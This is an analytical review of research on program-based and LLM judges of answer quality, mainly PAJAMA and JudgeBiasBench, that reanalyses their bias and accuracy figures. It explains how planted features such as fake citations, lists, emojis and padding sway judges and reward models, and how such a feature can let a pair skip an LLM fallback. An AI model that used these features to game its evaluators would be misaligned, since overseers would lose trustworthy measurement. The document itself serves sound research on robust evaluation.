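A vote from the relevance program has odds of 80/20, or 4 to 1, and a vote from the formatting program has odds of 75/25, or 3 to 1. In the clean trial, the relevance program votes for A and the formatting program votes for B, so the odds for A are 4/3, a probability of 57%. The citation adds a vote for B at odds of 70/30. This lowers the odds for A to 4/7, a probability of 36%, and B wins.

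PAJAMA can also send uncertain pairs to an LLM judge. If it did so whenever neither answer reached 60%, the LLM would judge the clean pair but not the pair with the fake citation, because the citation raises B to 64%. A planted feature can thus raise the committee's confidence enough for a pair to bypass the LLM judge.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
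| Model that writes the programs | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Programs | 52, all used | 80 candidates, 8 to 21 kept |
| Criteria | Six: structure, relevance, readability, bias, factuality, safety | Ten rubrics |
| Permitted tools | Any library, including small trained models | Standard Python only |
| Two equal scores | A vote for answer 2 | An abstention |
| Uncertain pairs | The programs decide | An LLM judge can decide |

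Some of the 2025 programs included neural networks. To judge factuality and safety, Huang and colleagues used small language models trained to check facts or detect hate speech. Those models could introduce biases that reading the surrounding code would not reveal.

### Order effects and ties

Like a reward model, each program scores one answer at a time. Its input includes neither the order of the answers nor any remarks around them, so PAJAMA's design protects it against those cues.

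Yet in 2025, PAJAMA gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped in only 85.92% of pairs. The rule that gave ties to the second answer probably explains the changed verdicts, although Huang and colleagues don't discuss it. If a program counts list items and neither answer has a list, both score zero and the program votes for whichever answer comes second, so its vote changes after the swap. When the remaining programs are closely divided, a few such votes can change the committee's verdict.

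In the 2026 version, a program abstains when the two answers tie, and none of the committee's verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. This fits the explanation, though other parts of the system changed too. The perfect score is still slightly puzzling, because in the accuracy tests Huang and colleagues pick a random winner whenever every program abstains, and a random pick would sometimes change between the two orders. Either at least one program voted on each pair in the position test, or Huang and colleagues treated full abstentions differently there.

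### Rubrics that reward the planted features

The design gives no similar protection against features inside an answer, and several rubrics reward the features that testers plant. The rubric for factual accuracy rewards "citations, specific names, dates, numbers". Another rewards numbered lists, bullet points and headers, and a third rewards precise numbers and named entities. A fake book reference with an author, a year and a page number could score well on the first and third.

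Some instructions work against such biases. The factual-accuracy rubric also penalises "overly precise unsourced statistics", and the conciseness rubric penalises filler and repetition. But a program limited to standard Python can't look up whether a book exists. It can only detect the form of a citation, which is the same for invented and real sources.

The code samples that Huang and colleagues published in 2025 show that a judge program can reward formatting directly. One function counts the lines that begin with a number, a dash or another list marker, and another counts headings and emphasis marks. For the structure criterion, they wrote, "More markers and structured elements indicate better quality." They attributed the very low win rate of answers with fake citations to a rubric that gave citations no extra weight, a safeguard that the 2026 rubrics removed.

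The 2026 programs evidently applied the formatting rubric, because a coding agent that later edited them to reduce bias removed bonuses for numbered lists, bullets and headers ending in a colon.

Among ordinary answers, good ones may well contain more specific numbers and clearer layout than bad ones, so a program that counts such features can predict human preferences fairly well. The correlation breaks when someone adds these features to a bad answer. High accuracy on a normal dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a program will react to planted features.

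Bias can also enter after the code is written. GPT-4 produced the labels in two of the five datasets, JudgeLM and Prometheus. These labels appear in the examples shown to the model that writes the programs, and they determine which thresholds and programs are kept. If GPT-4 favoured some irrelevant feature, programs that reward it would look more accurate and be more likely to be kept. Huang and colleagues defend the labels by citing over 90% agreement with human grades for JudgeLM and a correlation of 0.897 with human scores for Prometheus. These figures support the labels' general quality but don't rule out a consistent preference in the cases where GPT-4 and humans disagree.

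The label model can make a shared bias worse. Ratner and colleagues give an example with ten sources. Five always vote alike and are right only half the time, while the other five make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the five identical sources are 100% accurate and the five good ones 50%, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. It could also overestimate the accuracy of several PAJAMA programs that all reward bullet points, though less dramatically. The similarity check removes near-copies, but two programs with different code can still both count bullets.

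Huang and Sala, two of PAJAMA's developers, also worked on *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which addresses this problem for committees of LLM judges. *CARE* argues that averaging or majority voting can amplify mistakes when all the judges favour, say, long answers. Its method assumes that each score reflects both a hidden quality and hidden distractions, and tries to separate them. It reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. By default, the method treats whatever causes the strongest shared variation in the scores as quality. This would fail if most judges reacted more strongly to length than to quality, so the paper suggests checking against a small set of human ratings in such cases.

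Huang and colleagues acknowledge that programs may inherit biases from the model that writes them, but argue that transparent code makes these biases unusually easy to find and fix. This is an advantage over an LLM judge, whose written reasons may not reveal what influenced its verdict. Someone reading the code can spot a bonus for bullet points without running an experiment. But measuring how often that bonus changes the committee's verdict still requires a test with planted features, because the effect depends on thresholds, weights and the other programs.

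### What the programs cost in accuracy

Huang and colleagues tested the 2026 version on five datasets of answer pairs with known preferences. The table shows some of the judges they compared.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Pairs judged per second |
|---|---|---|
| PAJAMA | 78.11% | 439 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.65% | 36 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 79.70% | 9.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 85.72% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.68% | 1.8 |
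| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.77% | 8.8 |

The programs scored 7.6 points below GPT-5 Thinking, which the paper calls the strongest proprietary judge. But GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-14B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, both scored higher than GPT-5 Thinking. The programs made about 80% more errors than Qwen2.5-14B.

The averages count every pair equally, so the three largest datasets dominate. Counting each dataset equally would lower PAJAMA's figure to about 76%. More than half of the pairs come from JudgeLM and Prometheus, where "accuracy" means agreement with GPT-4. On the two datasets with human test labels, the programs beat GPT-5 Thinking on MultiPref (72% to 68%) but lost to it on PandaLM (70% to 83%).

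In their June 2026 draft, Huang and colleagues report removing ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, excluding coding and maths questions, and requiring a minimum score gap in the datasets scored by models. All the judges therefore faced relatively clear cases, and their accuracy would probably be lower on an unfiltered set.

A good deal of the accuracy comes from the rubrics. Without them, Claude wrote more repetitive programs, and accuracy on JudgeLM fell from 81.1% to 66.6%. Accuracy also fell on three other datasets but rose by about a point on PandaLM. Programs written by GPT-4o scored 6.6 points lower than Claude's on Prometheus and 8.3 points lower on JudgeLM. Reusing programs on a new dataset, with the thresholds, selection and weights refitted, lowered scores by 1.6 points on average.

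Huang and colleagues also report that a few dozen validation pairs are enough, because accuracy barely changed when they used only 5% of the set. But they cut the data only for the label model, which doesn't use the correct answers, and kept the same committee, so the test doesn't show that a few dozen labels would be enough to choose good programs and thresholds.

PAJAMA's strength is speed. On 24 processor threads, it judged about 50 times as many pairs per second as Qwen2.5-14B did on a graphics card. The exact ratio is uncertain because the June draft and the July version report identical speeds for the judges that appear in both, even though the June draft has LLM judges reply with only a letter and the July version also asks for a justification, which takes longer to generate.

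Writing the programs cost $7.21 for Prometheus, while using GPT-4 to label 20,000 pairs would cost an estimated $363.97. The gap widens with more pairs because running the programs adds no fees. However, GPT-4 is an old and expensive model, and an open model such as Qwen2.5-14B also has no fee per verdict, only hardware costs.

### Sending uncertain pairs to an LLM

The committee's verdict is uncertain when its programs disagree or the label model's probability is close to 50%. Sending such pairs to an LLM judge can be more accurate than using either kind of judge alone. When OLMo-2-7B judged the least certain 32% of pairs, accuracy reached 80.0%, compared with 75.0% for that model alone and 78.1% for the programs alone. The hybrid was also 2.9 times as fast as the LLM alone.

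The benefit of combining the programs with an LLM depends on the model. Accuracy fell steadily as OLMo-2-1B, a very weak model, judged more of the pairs. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy rose with every additional pair the LLM judged, so using the programs saved time but lowered accuracy. When 42% of pairs went to Qwen2.5-14B, the hybrid scored 84.8% and ran a little over twice as fast as the LLM alone, which scored 87.7%.

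The fallback also brings back the LLM's biases, including position bias, for the pairs the LLM decides. The programs' results on these pairs are close, so the pairs may resemble the equally good answers on which OLMo-2-13B nearly always changed its verdict when their order was swapped. Huang and colleagues tested only the programs for bias, so their results don't apply to the hybrid.

### Reward models trained on the programs' verdicts

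Programs can also label training data for a reward model, which may then learn to judge answers the programs handle badly. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 20,000 pairs from Prometheus and another copy on 20,000 from JudgeLM, once with PAJAMA's labels and once with GPT-4's. The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 depends on the gap between their scores r₁ and r₂:

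P(answer 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

On new pairs from the same datasets, reward models trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher than those trained on PAJAMA's, by 97.2% to 92.2% on Prometheus and 90.2% to 82.8% on JudgeLM. On RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, PAJAMA's labels gave the higher scores, by 55.8% to 52.2% with Prometheus data and 61.6% to 57.5% with JudgeLM data. All four RewardBench scores are weak, since random guessing would score 50%. Nearly half of PAJAMA's lead there with JudgeLM data comes from a single set of maths pairs.

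The 2025 results were less favourable. With PAJAMA's labels, Huang and colleagues' reward models did better in RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category on two of three datasets, but much worse in ordinary chat and reasoning on all three.

Chat Hard is the category most relevant to bias, because it includes pairs designed to mislead a judge. In two of its subsets, the worse answer responds to a different instruction from the user's but may look just as polished. The 2026 reward model trained on PAJAMA's Prometheus labels chose the right answer in only 15% and 16% of these pairs, compared with 40% and 23% for the one trained on GPT-4's labels. Random guessing would score about 50%, so PAJAMA's model had probably learned to reward some surface feature of the wrong answers. With the JudgeLM labels, PAJAMA's model scored 45% and 42%, ahead of GPT-4's at 35% and 30%, but still below chance.

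## Experiments on pairs of equally good answers

If two answers are equally good, a fake citation or a row of emojis in one of them gives a judge no good reason to change its choice. Huang and colleagues tested PAJAMA on such pairs in both of their papers. In 2025 they concluded that programs resist bias better than LLM judges do. In 2026 they claimed only that programs are about as resistant as an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters, though with a lower flip rate on average. Programs had a clear advantage in these tests when the order of the answers changed, but a much less clear one for features inside an answer.

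### Where the pairs come from

Most of the pairs come from a dataset that Chen and colleagues published in 2024 with *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*. Huang and colleagues use it to test for position, gender, rich-content and reference bias. In 2026 they added a test for verbosity bias, using pairs from CALM.

The researchers test for position bias by swapping the two answers, and for the other biases by editing one of them. Huang and colleagues describe the edits most precisely in the instructions they wrote for a coding agent in 2026. The gender edit rewrites one answer from a male-only perspective. The rich-content edit adds headers, bullet points and emojis but keeps the substance. The reference edit adds fake or irrelevant citations, and the verbosity edit adds filler.

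With two of these edits, the answers may not be equally good. An answer written only for men may be less useful to the person who asked, so a judge could have a sound reason to reject it. In the CALM pairs, one answer was already weaker, and Ye and colleagues padded that one.

Neither paper reports how many pairs come from Chen and colleagues, but PAJAMA's 2025 percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 142. For example, 2.82% is 4 pairs and 85.92% is 122. With 142 pairs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points at 95% confidence. CALM's verbosity set has 500 pairs.

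### The 2025 results

Huang and colleagues compared a committee of 52 programs with four LLM judges, averaging three runs for each LLM. The first table shows consistency, the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

| Judge | Position | Gender | Rich content | Reference | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 45.07 | 50.59 | 60.33 | 53.05 | 52.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.76 | 22.54 | 60.56 | 60.33 | 42.55 |
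| Qwen3-8B | 58.45 | 39.20 | 50.70 | 50.00 | 49.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.58 | 43.43 | 53.29 | 44.13 | 48.36 |
| PAJAMA | 85.92 | 55.63 | 58.45 | 57.75 | 64.19 |

The second shows the biased-response win rate, also in percent.

| Judge | Gender | Rich content | Reference | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 11.27 | 45.54 | 53.52 | 36.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.29 | 44.84 | 79.81 | 47.98 |
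| Qwen3-8B | 4.93 | 25.59 | 49.77 | 26.76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.93 | 45.77 | 81.22 | 43.97 |
| PAJAMA | 15.49 | 27.46 | 2.82 | 20.26 |

The abstract reports that PAJAMA improved consistency by 15.83% and reduced biased responses by 23.7% compared with Qwen2.5-14B. Both figures are percentage-point differences between the printed averages.

PAJAMA's three win rates average 15.26%, but the paper prints 20.26%. A misprint in a single win rate is unlikely to be the cause, because that rate would have to be about 15 points higher, and no whole number of pairs out of 142 gives the required value. If the printed average is the mistake, PAJAMA's lead over Qwen2.5-14B is 28.7 points, larger than the paper claims. PAJAMA's printed average consistency is also slightly off, since the four scores average 64.44%.

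Most of PAJAMA's lead over Qwen2.5-14B in win rate comes from the fake-citation test, where PAJAMA's rate was 78 points lower. PAJAMA was also 18 points lower on rich content, but it did worse on gender, with 15.49% against 4.93%. Without the fake-citation test, PAJAMA would average 21.5% and Qwen2.5-14B 25.4%, and Qwen3-8B would beat both with 15.3%.

The headline comparison also favors PAJAMA because it uses Qwen2.5-14B. That model was the largest of the four LLM judges, but Llama3-8B was more consistent and Qwen3-8B had a much lower win rate. Against the best LLM judge on each measure, PAJAMA's reported lead falls to 11.8 points for consistency and 6.5 points for win rate.

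The cited answers' win rate was far below the clean baseline of roughly 40%, so something in the programs apparently penalised them. The paper's explanation, that the rubric gives citations no extra weight, can't account for so large a drop.

The published code samples suggest one way this could happen without any rule about citations. A relevance program compares the words in the question and the answer. A citation's author name and book title mostly add words that the question doesn't contain, which lowers the similarity score. Other programs measure readability and repetition, which a citation can also change.

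The consistency scores were low for every judge. A judge that chose at random in each trial would score 50%, and the LLM judges averaged between 43% and 52%. PAJAMA's scores for the three content edits were a little higher, at 56% to 58%. Its programs always give the same text the same score, so the edits, or some other difference between the two trials, must have caused it to change its verdict in more than 40% of pairs.

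### The 2026 results

In the second experiment, Huang and colleagues compared eight programs they had selected on the Prometheus dataset with nine LLM judges from three families of open models. The largest judge had 14 billion parameters. The table shows flip rates in percent. The last column averages the rates for the four content biases and excludes position bias.

| Judge | Position | Rich content | Reference | Gender | Verbosity | Average of five | Average of four content biases |
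|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 59.36 | 17.94 | 21.87 | 18.93 | 21.16 | 27.85 | 20.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82.82 | 10.99 | 26.62 | 4.51 | 18.47 | 28.68 | 15.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 93.52 | 1.83 | 2.11 | 1.55 | 1.67 | 20.14 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.14 | 15.21 | 13.10 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 17.84 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.08 | 10.00 | 12.54 | 0.42 | 1.27 | 13.66 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.48 | 15.77 | 17.32 | 4.65 | 41.13 | 29.07 | 19.7 |
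| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.77 | 17.89 | 11.83 | 0.42 | 12.27 | 19.63 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.48 | 19.86 | 13.10 | 0.99 | 11.20 | 18.33 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.00 | 16.06 | 18.17 | 0.99 | 2.87 | 15.61 | 9.5 |
| PAJAMA | 0.00 | 23.13 | 20.30 | 7.69 | 9.34 | 12.09 | 15.1 |

PAJAMA has the lowest average flip rate of the ten judges, at 12.09%, but only because its flip rate for position bias is zero by design. On the four content biases it averages 15.1%, which is worse than six of the nine LLM judges, including Qwen2.5-14B (9.5%) and Gemma-3-12B (6.1%).

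PAJAMA's weakest result is for rich content, where it has the highest flip rate of all ten judges. This fits the design of the 2026 programs, since one of their rubrics rewards lists and headers. PAJAMA also has the second-highest flip rate for gender, after the smallest OLMo model.

The win rates, again in percent, give a different ranking.

| Judge | Rich content | Reference | Gender | Verbosity | Average |
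|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 61.73 | 71.22 | 65.25 | 32.69 | 57.72 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 14.08 | 31.55 | 7.32 | 57.53 | 27.62 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 89.58 | 77.32 | 50.99 | 2.00 | 54.97 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.73 | 52.82 | 22.25 | 0.33 | 36.03 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.04 | 48.87 | 15.77 | 1.47 | 28.29 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.17 | 62.96 | 49.44 | 61.47 | 58.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.07 | 61.13 | 21.83 | 29.20 | 44.31 |
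| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.77 | 45.63 | 17.61 | 19.60 | 37.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.39 | 42.82 | 5.49 | 7.87 | 24.64 |
| PAJAMA | 48.92 | 47.10 | 46.27 | 16.84 | 39.78 |

The ideal win rate for equally good answers is about 50%, and PAJAMA's win rates for formatting, citations and gender are between 46% and 49%. Huang and colleagues instead treat a lower win rate as better, and by that standard PAJAMA's average of 39.78% is much worse than Qwen2.5-14B's 24.64%. Without clean baselines, we can't tell from these figures whether PAJAMA is more or less biased than Qwen2.5-14B.

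The verbosity test is easier to interpret because the padded answer is the weaker one, so a judge's error rate is how often it picks that answer. PAJAMA picked it in 17% of pairs. Huang and colleagues point out that PAJAMA made fewer errors than the 7-billion-parameter models, and they attribute this to programs that penalise answers for being too short or too long. However, Qwen2.5-14B made fewer than half as many errors as PAJAMA, and Gemma-3-4B made almost none.

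### The order of the answers in the content tests

The gender results are strange if the paired answers were equally good. After the edit, Qwen2.5-14B chose the male-only answer in 5.49% of pairs, but its verdict changed in only 0.99%, so it must have rejected about 94% of the same answers before the edit. Either those answers were worse to begin with, or something other than quality decided the verdicts.

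Answer order is a plausible cause. Huang and colleagues say they randomised the order in their accuracy tests, but they don't say whether they did so in the content-bias tests. Readers can check this from their results.

Suppose that swapping the answers changes a judge's verdict in a share p of pairs. In those pairs, the judge follows the position, whichever answer is there. If the answer chosen for editing came first in half of all pairs, it would win about half of those decided by position. The share it wins before the edit should then satisfy:

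p/2 ≤ clean baseline ≤ 1 − p/2

For OLMo-2-13B, p is 93.52%, so its clean baseline should be between 47% and 53% in every test. But the baseline calculated from its win rate and flip rate is between 88% and 91% for rich content, and between 75% and 79% for citations. For Qwen2.5-14B, the baseline in the gender test should be at least 20%, but it was between 4% and 7%. Sampling error is too small to explain these gaps. The order of the answers was probably not balanced, unless the content tests used different pairs from the position test.

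The two larger OLMo models have almost opposite win rates: 14% and 90% for formatting, 32% and 77% for citations, and 58% and 2% for padding. This would be expected if the 7B model preferred one position, the 13B model preferred the other, and the planted feature usually appeared in the same position within each test. The gender results, 7% and 51%, fit this pattern less well.

OLMo-2-13B does take the quality of the answers into account. It chose the right answer in 95% of Prometheus pairs with the order randomised, whereas a judge that always chose the same position would score about 50%. It seems to choose by position when it detects little difference in quality, and the bias tests try to match the answers in quality. Its position flip rate of 93.5% on matched pairs therefore doesn't mean that position decides most of its verdicts in ordinary use.

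A strong preference for one position also makes a judge's content flip rate misleadingly low, which probably explains why OLMo-2-13B has the lowest rate.

A crude correction is to divide each judge's flip rate by the share of pairs that position didn't decide. For the three content biases from the dataset of Chen and colleagues, this raises Qwen2.5-14B's average from 11.7% to 19.6% and Gemma-3-12B's from 7.6% to 13.7%. PAJAMA's stays at 17.0%, which would place it second, behind Gemma-3-12B. The correction raises the LLM judges' rates too much, since a strong feature can sometimes overcome a preference for a position. But it shows that PAJAMA ranks poorly on content biases partly because strong position bias lowers the LLM judges' flip rates.

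The test also leaves out stronger and newer judges. Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Thinking, but not their bias. After their June draft, they added OLMo-3, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models to the accuracy tests but left the bias table unchanged. The position flip rates of 40% to 94% therefore describe small models that were already dated in 2026. Later tests of newer judges give a better idea of how much PAJAMA's immunity matters.

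### Why the two experiments disagree

On their project page, Huang and colleagues describe the 2025 paper as a preliminary workshop version of the 2026 one. Both papers test PAJAMA, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as judges. The table compares these judges' results in the two papers, with the 2025 consistency scores converted to flip rates.

| Judge | Bias | Flip rate, 2025 | Flip rate, 2026 | Win rate, 2025 | Win rate, 2026 |
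|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 77.46 | 0.99 | 19.29 | 17.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rich content | 39.44 | 19.86 | 44.84 | 65.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reference | 39.67 | 13.10 | 79.81 | 45.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gender | 56.57 | 0.99 | 4.93 | 5.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rich content | 46.71 | 16.06 | 45.77 | 42.39 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reference | 55.87 | 18.17 | 81.22 | 42.82 |
| PAJAMA | Gender | 44.37 | 7.69 | 15.49 | 46.27 |
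| PAJAMA | Rich content | 41.55 | 23.13 | 27.46 | 48.92 |
| PAJAMA | Reference | 42.25 | 20.30 | 2.82 | 47.10 |

The largest change is in the test with fake citations. In 2025, answers with fake citations won 81.22% of pairs with Qwen2.5-14B and 2.82% with PAJAMA. In 2026, they won 42.82% and 47.10%, respectively, so PAJAMA went from 78 points better than Qwen2.5-14B to 4 points worse.

PAJAMA's change could come from its new programs, since only the 2026 rubrics reward citations.

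But new programs can't explain why the win rate for cited answers nearly halved with both Qwen models, so something else in the test must have changed. Huang and colleagues may have used a different prompt, placed the cited answer in a different position or selected different pairs. The order of the answers could also have affected PAJAMA in 2025, because its programs gave ties to the second answer at that time. The 2025 paper doesn't include the prompt for the LLM judges or describe the order, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

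The gender results suggest that the clean trials changed between 2025 and 2026. Qwen2.5-14B chose the male-only answer in about 5% of perturbed trials in both years, but its flip rate fell from 57% to 1%. In 2025, it must therefore have chosen that answer before it was edited in at least half of the pairs, compared with 4% to 7% in 2026. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern. If the model and the dataset were the same in both years, the clean trials must have been set up differently.

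The 2026 discussion of the bias results doesn't mention the earlier figures. Until someone explains the difference, the large contrast over citations reported in 2025 is weak evidence about LLM judges or programs in general.

### Repairing the programs

The strongest argument for a judge made of programs is that people can edit it. Huang and colleagues gave the judge's code to the coding agent Claude Code and asked it to find and remove any rewards for superficial features, such as the bonuses for lists. They then repeated the bias tests.

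| Bias | Flip rate, before | Flip rate, after | Win rate, before | Win rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Rich content | 23.13 | 13.74 | 48.92 | 53.28 |
| Reference | 20.30 | 17.29 | 47.10 | 43.17 |
| Gender | 7.69 | 3.70 | 46.27 | 36.17 |
| Verbosity | 9.34 | 3.25 | 16.84 | 9.68 |
| Average | 12.09 | 7.60 | 39.78 | 35.58 |

The flip rate fell for all four content biases, and its average across them dropped from 15.1% to 9.5%, the same as Qwen2.5-14B's. PAJAMA kept its perfect score for position bias. Huang and colleagues conclude that bias can now be patched like a software bug.

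Some of the improvements amount to only a few pairs. Unlike the 2025 figures, PAJAMA's 2026 percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 142. They fit slightly smaller totals, mostly between 130 and 141, as they would if Huang and colleagues left out pairs on which the whole committee abstained. That would also explain why random picks didn't lower the score for position, which was perfect.

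On that reading, the repair reduced flips from 31 to 18 for rich content, from 27 to 23 for citations, and from about 10 to 5 for gender. The drop for citations could easily be due to chance. The drop for verbosity, from roughly 45 flips to 16 in a set of 500 pairs, is more convincing.

Bias from citations may be hard to repair because citations affect many measurements. The agent can delete a bonus for book titles, but a citation still adds names, numbers and length, which other parts of the code may respond to. The instructions also allowed credit for citations that are relevant to the question, and a short program can judge relevance only crudely, for example by comparing words.

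For rich content, the flip rate fell by 9.39 points while the win rate rose by 4.36. Both could happen if the original programs had often switched away from answers when formatting was added, since making the programs less sensitive to formatting would then help those answers win. The agent's edits might also have changed which answers the programs chose before the formatting was added. With about 140 pairs, though, the rise in win rate is only about five extra wins and may be chance.

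The gender results suggest that the clean verdicts did change. PAJAMA's clean baseline was between 39% and 54% before the repair and between 32% and 40% after it. These ranges barely overlap, so much of the 10-point fall in the win rate probably comes from a general change in the programs' preferences that has little to do with the male-only wording.

Huang and colleagues told the agent to preserve each program's original purpose, but they don't report how accurate the programs were after the repair. Before the repair, the committee chose the right answer in 88.78% of Prometheus pairs. Removing credit for lists and specific evidence could lower that figure. A low flip rate doesn't rule this out, because a program could achieve one by scoring answers on an irrelevant but stable feature.

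The agent also knew from its instructions which four content biases the test would contain and how each edit changes an answer. The printed prompt includes none of the test pairs, so the agent probably couldn't tailor the code to particular answers. Still, the results show resistance only to biases that someone has already identified and described. A harder test would keep one bias secret during the repair, or plant a feature that the instructions don't mention, such as an emotional tone.

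The comparison with LLM judges is uneven for the same reason. The programs received detailed descriptions of the four biases, while the LLM judges' scores came from the original tests, without those descriptions. Rerunning the tests with the same descriptions in the LLM judges' prompts would make the comparison fairer.

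## Experiments in which one answer is known to be better

Many researchers use pairs in which one answer is better, either because people preferred it or because it is the only correct one. They plant the bias so that it favors the worse answer, then count how often the judge stops choosing the better one. That count is meaningful only if the better answer is still better after the edit, which is hard to ensure.

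### JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of user requests, each with two answers and a human preference between them. Seven of the twelve tests use rewritten versions of both answers, and the tests for gender and race add an identity cue before the better one. These nine tests began with 500 pairs each, and 3,004 of the 4,500 pairs passed Gemini 2.5 Pro's check. The other three tests change only the order of the answers or the text around them, so the researchers kept all 1,500 of those pairs without checking them.

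The 18 judges are seven general-purpose models, four models trained specifically to judge, and seven reward models. The reward models took only the nine tests that edit an answer. The table shows the bias sensitivity rate for eight of the judges. This rate is the percentage of a judge's correct verdicts on clean inputs that became wrong when the bias was added.

| Judge | Kind | All tests | Length | Formatting | Fake citation | Race cue | Position |
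|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General | 35.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 21.7 | 52.8 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | General | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 11.8 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | General | 12.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 16.9 | 25.4 |
| Auto-J-13B | Trained to judge | 38.5 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 42.4 | 23.8 | 15.5 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Trained to judge | 42.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
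| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 21.1 | – |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 25.0 | 30.8 | 40.4 | 9.8 | 55.0 | – |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning before the verdict helps a judge resist bias, because Claude-3.7-Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini (12.3%) had the lowest rates among the judges that write their verdicts. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, had nearly the same rate as o4-mini. The other non-reasoning judges were much smaller or older, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

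The same problem affects their finding that models trained to judge are more easily swayed than general-purpose ones. All four trained judges are small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The best of them, Selene-1-Mini, had a rate of 23.9%, slightly below the 26.9% of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

For reward models, the evidence about training is a little better. Skywork's earlier reward model and its V2 successor both build on Llama-3.1-8B, but the earlier model lost 20.6% of its correct verdicts after the edits, while V2 lost 11.4%. Zhou and colleagues credit V2's larger and cleaner set of human preferences. Accuracy on clean pairs wouldn't have shown which reward models were robust. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 got 83.1% of clean pairs right and Skywork's V2 got 83.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts after the edits, about twice V2's share.

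Zhou and colleagues name length, position and formatting as the most persistent biases. Their results largely support this for length and formatting, since even Claude-3.7-Sonnet lost 22% of its correct verdicts to formatting. Position mostly affected weaker judges. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini all lost a smaller share of correct verdicts to position than they did across the twelve tests together.

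### How much of the sensitivity could be noise

The verdicts that changed from wrong to right help to show how much of a sensitivity rate could be noise.

| Judge | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy lost (points) | Sensitivity | Sensitivity after subtracting possible noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 | 35.2% | 31.1% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 1,251 | 352 | 20.0 | 42.4% | 30.2% |
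| DeepSeek-R1 | 444 | 222 | 4.9 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 437 | 340 | 2.2 | 12.4% | 2.7% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 2.1 | 10.2% | 2.5% |

If a judge is merely inconsistent, about as many of its verdicts should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The number that changed from wrong to right is therefore a rough upper limit on how many of the changes from right to wrong were due to noise.

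Up to 291 of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's 384 new mistakes could be noise, which leaves at least 93 caused by the planted features. The features therefore turned between 2.5% and 10.2% of its initially correct verdicts into mistakes. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range is 31.1% to 35.2%. By sensitivity, GPT-3.5-Turbo looks about three and a half times as easy to sway as Claude-3.7-Sonnet, but it lost ten times as much accuracy.

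A repeat of the clean trial would narrow these ranges, but Zhou and colleagues' statistics don't include one. Besides noise, a wrong verdict might become right because the judge penalizes fake citations and someone added one to the bad answer. Newer judges often seem to penalize such additions. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, when a judge changed its verdict, it moved away from the altered answer in 89% of cases after someone added a fabricated citation and in 97% after an emotional rewrite. These figures depend partly on which answer carries the feature, since a judge that already prefers that answer can only move away from it.

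### Edits that also weaken the better answer

In the seven rewriting tests, Zhou and colleagues added the feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. This makes the contrast stronger but a changed verdict harder to interpret. The change may reflect a bias toward the added feature, or the better answer may have lost something useful.

The risk varies with the feature. Removing an emotional tone probably matters little to the reader. The test for concreteness bias concerns specific details, numbers and technical terms, and an answer may be less informative without them. If the better answer cites a real source, the test for reference bias could remove the citation. A how-to guide may be harder to follow without its numbered steps.

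The human check of the edited pairs can't settle the matter, because annotators were told to ignore the planted feature when deciding whether the better answer was still better. They were to say no only if the edit changed which answer was better in substance. An annotator who thought that removing the headings made the better answer worse would therefore still have marked it as better.

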